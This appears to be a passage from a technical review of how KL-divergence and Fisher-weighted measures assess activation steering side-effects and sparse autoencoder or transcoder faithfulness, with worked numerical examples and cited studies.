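Predicting whether steering will work is easier than predicting its side-effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divided the distance between two contrasting sets of activations by the spread within each set. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers to multiple-choice questions. The paper didn't test whether the ratio also predicts damage to free-form text.

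### Side-effects in long generations

The largest study of side-effects in generated text, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), used ratings from a separate language model instead of KL divergence. It steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or brevity, and had the responses rated for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side-effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random steering directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

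Similarity between steering vectors predicted side-effects poorly, with the best of several similarity measures explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that side-effects can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Neither cosine similarity nor its Fisher version, $u_i^\top G u_j$, depends on the order of the two vectors, so they can't predict these opposite effects.

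A better approach is to compute how much one steering vector moves the score for another behaviour, $q_j^\top u_i$. Ong and colleagues do something similar. They learn from unsteered text how a change at one layer affects a later layer, then apply a linear probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. For the side-effects they flagged as major, this method correctly predicted the direction of the effect 68% to 78% of the time.

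None of these studies measured both next-token divergence and harm in long responses, so how well one tracks the other is unknown. There is a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to help much. If the KL divergence between whole responses is $D$, the probability of any particular kind of response can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point, the total divergence over the entire response would have to be no more than 0.0002 nats. The steering in Entesari and colleagues' experiment caused a divergence of 47.5 nats, measured on unsteered text.

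Small divergences can also matter a lot. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses a dangerous request, and steering raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 5%. The divergence at that token is only 0.025 nats, but harmful answers become five times as common. A change of tone throughout a long response could produce a total divergence hundreds of times as large and do no harm.

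Ong and colleagues' design would be a good basis for a direct test. Researchers could sum the KL divergence over all tokens of the steered responses and check whether steering vectors with a larger total cause more or larger side-effects. They could then repeat the check separately for safety-related behaviours, where a low total would be most misleading if the side-effects were in fact many or large.

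## What can an output-sensitive measure miss?

Output KL divergence measures how much an error changes specific predictions on a specific sample of text, and the pullback Fisher metric $G$ approximates this divergence. An error that doesn't change those predictions can still affect the model's behavior in other circumstances, or matter to a researcher who wants to know how the model works.

### Information the next prediction doesn't use

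Suppose a text begins "Elena was born in Lisbon". The activation at "Lisbon" probably encodes that the city is in Portugal, but the next word is likely to be "and" or "in" whatever the country. If an SAE drops the country, its error has almost zero length under a $G$ computed from that next-word prediction. The missing information matters only if the text later mentions the local currency or language.

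Cavanagh and colleagues measured the distance between messages to their bank chatbot using only the first token of each reply. If two messages both lead to replies that start with "I", the distance between them can be near zero even though the chatbot goes on to block the card in one reply and refuses in the other.

Summing the divergence over later tokens helps, but it weights each use of the information by how often that use occurs. If 1% of continuations depend on Elena's country, and losing that information adds 3 nats of divergence in those cases, the expected divergence over the whole continuation is only 0.03 nats.

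A better reply is to test the same activation with several continuations. In these models, an activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Lisbon" is the same whatever comes after it. Researchers can append "The country's capital is" or "People there speak" and measure how the error changes each answer. If they add up the matrices for all the continuations, a direction has zero length under the sum only when it has zero length under every matrix. This requires extra runs of the model for each continuation, and it covers only the continuations researchers think to test.

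Large errors can also affect the output even when the measure gives them zero length. *ScopeSAE* splits each reconstruction error into a part along the gradient of the next token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the perpendicular part has no effect on the loss, so sensitivity-weighted distortion (SWD) would score it as zero. Yet adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.33 nats. Also removing the components along the logit gradients of the three most likely tokens gave an increase of 0.35 nats. The errors may have been too large for a first-order estimate, and errors at neighbouring positions may also have interacted.

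### Information only a researcher would read

A researcher may be looking for information that doesn't affect the output on any prompt they try. For example, people often train a linear probe on activations to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. A reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions but make the probe inaccurate.

Deshpande measures this kind of loss directly. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ hold one target number for each, such as 1 for French text and 0 for anything else. Ridge regression finds the linear weights $w$ that minimise the average squared prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$. Its predictions for the same activations are

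$$K_X\,y, \quad\text{where}\quad K_X = XX^\top\big(XX^\top + n\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Fitting a new regression to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ gives $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$. The distortion for the target $y$ is $\|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}} y\|^2$, and summing it over an orthonormal basis of targets gives $\|K_X - K_{\hat{X}}\|_F^2$.

We can calculate this distortion for the earlier example of two reconstructions with equal squared error. The activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One reconstruction makes the first activation too long by 0.5, and the other makes the second too long by 0.5. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first reconstruction has a distortion of 0.037 for the target that picks out the first activation and zero for the target that picks out the second. For the other reconstruction, the two values are swapped.

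Unlike squared error, the distortion also caps the weight of high-variance directions. Leaving a direction with singular value $\sigma$ out of a low-rank reconstruction adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error and $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\lambda)\big)^2$ to the distortion. The second quantity never exceeds 1, so a direction with very large variance adds little more to the distortion than any other direction that a probe can read easily.

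Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs add this distortion to the usual loss. In the three pairs trained on GPT-2 small, they reduced the distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% on new text, with almost the same squared error and sparsity as the ordinary SAEs. The new SAE was clearly better for 67% to 69% of 4,096 random targets, but clearly worse for 9% to 10%. On synthetic data, naming the important targets in advance cut the median distortion for those targets by 25%.

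Deshpande warns that none of this guarantees anything about how the original network uses the reconstruction, because the network's later layers are frozen and can't be refitted as a probe can. If every activation is rotated in the same way, the distortion is exactly zero because a new probe can undo the rotation, but the later layers receive vectors they can't use correctly. The loss therefore also includes squared error. Information that probes can read may also stay spread across many latents. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes that used only five latents did slightly worse with the decoder-preserving SAE.

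### Confident predictions

The Fisher matrix shrinks as a prediction becomes more certain. With two tokens, A and B, an error that lowers A's logit by 1 relative to B's has a Fisher-weighted squared error of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A:

| Probability of A | $p(1-p)$ | Predicted KL (nats) | Exact KL (nats) | Empirical Fisher, if A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
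| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.000001 |

The exact divergence shrinks too, so $G$ is accurate for this prediction, but the error may still be harmful elsewhere. Suppose an SAE misrepresents a concept that appears mostly in boilerplate, such as software licences, where the model predicts every word with near certainty. The SAE will score well on such text, but the same error could do 250 times as much damage in an open-ended sentence.

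As in steering, the divergence can also be small even when a probability changes by a large factor. In the last row, B becomes 2.7 times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.0007 nats.

The empirical Fisher, which uses the token that actually came next, shrinks much faster. Its value in the table is $(1-p)^2$, so it drops by a factor of 250,000 from the first row to the last. This affects SWD in its original form.

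The same problem arises in elastic weight consolidation, the weight-protecting method in which van de Ven compared Fisher estimators. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that a network is usually confident about its training data by the end of a task. The gradients are then close to zero, so the weights that matter most for the right answer get low importance scores. They reverse the sign of every logit when computing the scores. In the two-token example, this changes the values for A to 0.25, 0.81 and 0.998, so importance rises with confidence. They report better results than with the original method on several benchmarks.

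That remedy suits weights but would be a poor way to score SAEs, because the reversed matrix no longer approximates a KL divergence and gives the most weight to the predictions that an error changes least. A simpler precaution is to report the divergence separately for confident and uncertain predictions, and to test each important latent in both kinds of context.

### Rare failures

Suppose one SAE raises the model's loss by 0.2 nats on every token. A second SAE does the same, but adds another 5 nats on one token in 10,000. Their average increases are 0.2000 and 0.2005 nats, a difference that is easy to overlook.

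An average over ordinary text can miss worse performance on a specific task. Deshpande's SAEs had slightly lower KL divergence on 2,048 passages of ordinary text, but they did worse at completing a sentence with the right name, a task the original model gets right 99.7% of the time.

Many evaluations are far smaller. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checks its replacement models by averaging the KL divergence at one position over 50 prompts for each stage of the task it studies. A fault that affects one prompt in a hundred has a 60% chance of affecting none of the 50.

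Reporting the tail of the distribution is an obvious improvement, and KL values have long tails. In Cavanagh and colleagues' data for Qwen3, the median divergence between two versions of a message was 0.20 nats, but a tenth of the pairs exceeded 1.5 nats. To show a rare failure clearly, though, the reported tail has to include few other tokens. On 100,000 tokens, the faulty SAE above fails about ten times, which raises the average over the worst 1% of tokens by only about 0.05 nats but the average over the worst ten tokens by about 5 nats. The sample also needs about 30,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure.

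A random sample of prompts won't contain a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a secret password. To detect it, researchers need prompts aimed at the behaviour or an optimiser that searches for the worst case. Worst-case scores depend on how long the search runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to switch off parts of their decomposed model, the divergence was still rising steeply after the first 20 steps. Such scores are useful for comparing methods under the same search, but they don't measure how often a failure will occur.

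### Same output, different mechanism

Output training can lead an SAE to the right prediction through a mechanism the network doesn't use, but the problem can also occur without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states more generally that matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in the tests.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns the same rule. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole output, because one active feature is sparser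 than three.

With simple illustrative weights, that feature adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. If $x_3$ drops to 0.5, the original network gives $(1, 1, 0.5)$ but this feature alone gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The original network treats the coordinates independently, whereas the transcoder makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs. Comparing the three substitution protocols wouldn't reveal this, because there is only one transcoder and no other errors for it to cancel.

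Larger replacements have more freedom to produce the same output through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a small Boolean network with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* similarly warns that pruning a network to find circuits can produce misleading explanations when the circuits are chosen only for small size and good task performance.

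The most direct reply is to intervene, as in the example with $x_3$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats this as part of what a replacement model is for, and says that perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. Olah's proposal, Jacobian matching, builds a version of this test into training. It adds the penalty

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

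which compares how the two respond to every small change in the input. Multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors gives a cheap estimate. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly off.

Olah cautions that a transcoder can lower the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which improves the Jacobian match without improving the explanation. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, activating it produces one large response in the Jacobian and nine small side effects of sharing neurons. A good explanation should leave out those side effects.

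Interventions also have to target something that both models represent. Overwriting the country in a chain from city to country to currency is a strong test, but researchers can run it only if they already suspect that the chain exists and know where the network stores the country. If the two models agree on many interventions, they are less likely to use different mechanisms, but they still might.

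### When the reconstruction predicts better than the model

*ScopeSAE* raises the opposite worry, that KL divergence might penalize an improvement. For each token, its SAE replaces the activation at the layer with the largest estimated effect on the prediction, rather than at a fixed layer. With 64 active latents on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this lowers cross-entropy by 0.20 nats, while a TopK SAE raises it by 0.10. Yet its KL divergence is more than four times TopK's (495 versus 109), which the paper attributes to sharper predictions rather than a damaged reconstruction. These values are probably totals over 512-token passages, or about 1 nat and 0.2 nats per token.

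The improvement in cross-entropy seems real. Using the correct next token to choose the layer could have leaked the answer, but cross-entropy fell by the same 0.21 nats when the method used the model's own top prediction instead.

A lower cross-entropy than the original model's implies that the original was poorly matched to the text. If a model's probabilities equalled the true frequencies of next tokens, any departure from them would raise cross-entropy by exactly the KL divergence. A fall of 0.20 nats therefore means the original model's predictions were at least 0.20 nats per token worse than the best possible ones. This is plausible here because all four models in the study were instruction-tuned and the test text came from ordinary web pages.

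The pattern of gains suggests a general increase in confidence. Cross-entropy fell by 0.44 nats where the original model's top token was correct and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. With changes of that size, average cross-entropy improves whenever the top token is correct more than about a quarter of the time. Scaling up the original model's logits might have a similar effect, but the paper's controls don't include that comparison.

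Other results count against reading the whole divergence as improvement:

- ReLU and Gated SAEs have even higher KL divergence (651 and 659) and make predictions worse, so a high value isn't a sign of sharpening.
- Adding back the part of the error along the gradient lowered cross-entropy by a further 0.11 nats. The SAE had therefore lost some useful information too.
- Fine-tuning only the decoder, with KL divergence in the loss, cut the divergence from 495 to 98. The improvement disappeared, and cross-entropy ended up 0.07 nats above the original's.

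The paper takes the fine-tuning result as evidence that its choice of layers causes the improvement. It also shows that the same latents can match the original model about as well as a TopK SAE does, and that the better predictions came from the mismatch.

For someone who wants to explain the original model, that mismatch is unfaithful even though it lowers cross-entropy. A researcher studying how the model handles uncertainty would be looking at a stand-in that is more certain than the model, including when the model is wrong. KL divergence correctly counts this as an error but can't distinguish a helpful departure from a harmful one, so the change in cross-entropy should be reported with it. The cross-entropy recovered of 1.03 in this study should then count as a deviation from the perfect score of 1, not as an improvement on it.

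### What a squared-error term adds

As in Fisher-weighted training, squared error can serve as a second term in the score:

$$e^\top G e + \mu\|e\|^2 = e^\top (G + \mu I)\,e .$$

Every direction now has a length of at least $\sqrt{\mu}$ per unit of error, so error in any direction counts toward the score. This also limits the effect of confident predictions, because the second term stays the same when $G$ shrinks. The protection is crude because the second term gives equal weight to everything $G$ misses, whether that is the country of Elena's birth or random noise, and a larger $\mu$ brings back the original problem with squared error. The second term also does little to catch rare failures, because a concept that seldom appears contributes little to the average of either term.

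Squared error also restricts which mechanisms a replacement model can use. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Requiring each transcoder to match its own layer's output has a similar effect.

However, the restriction works only between layers, and the transcoder in Olah's toy model went wrong within a single layer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed with known true features, a transcoder reached a normalised squared error of 0.01. Yet the directions it wrote to the output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true ones, an angle of about 45°. An SAE with an error of 0.038 had a similarity of 0.47. The dictionary with the lower squared error was therefore the better one, but its error didn't show how far its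 directions were from the true ones.
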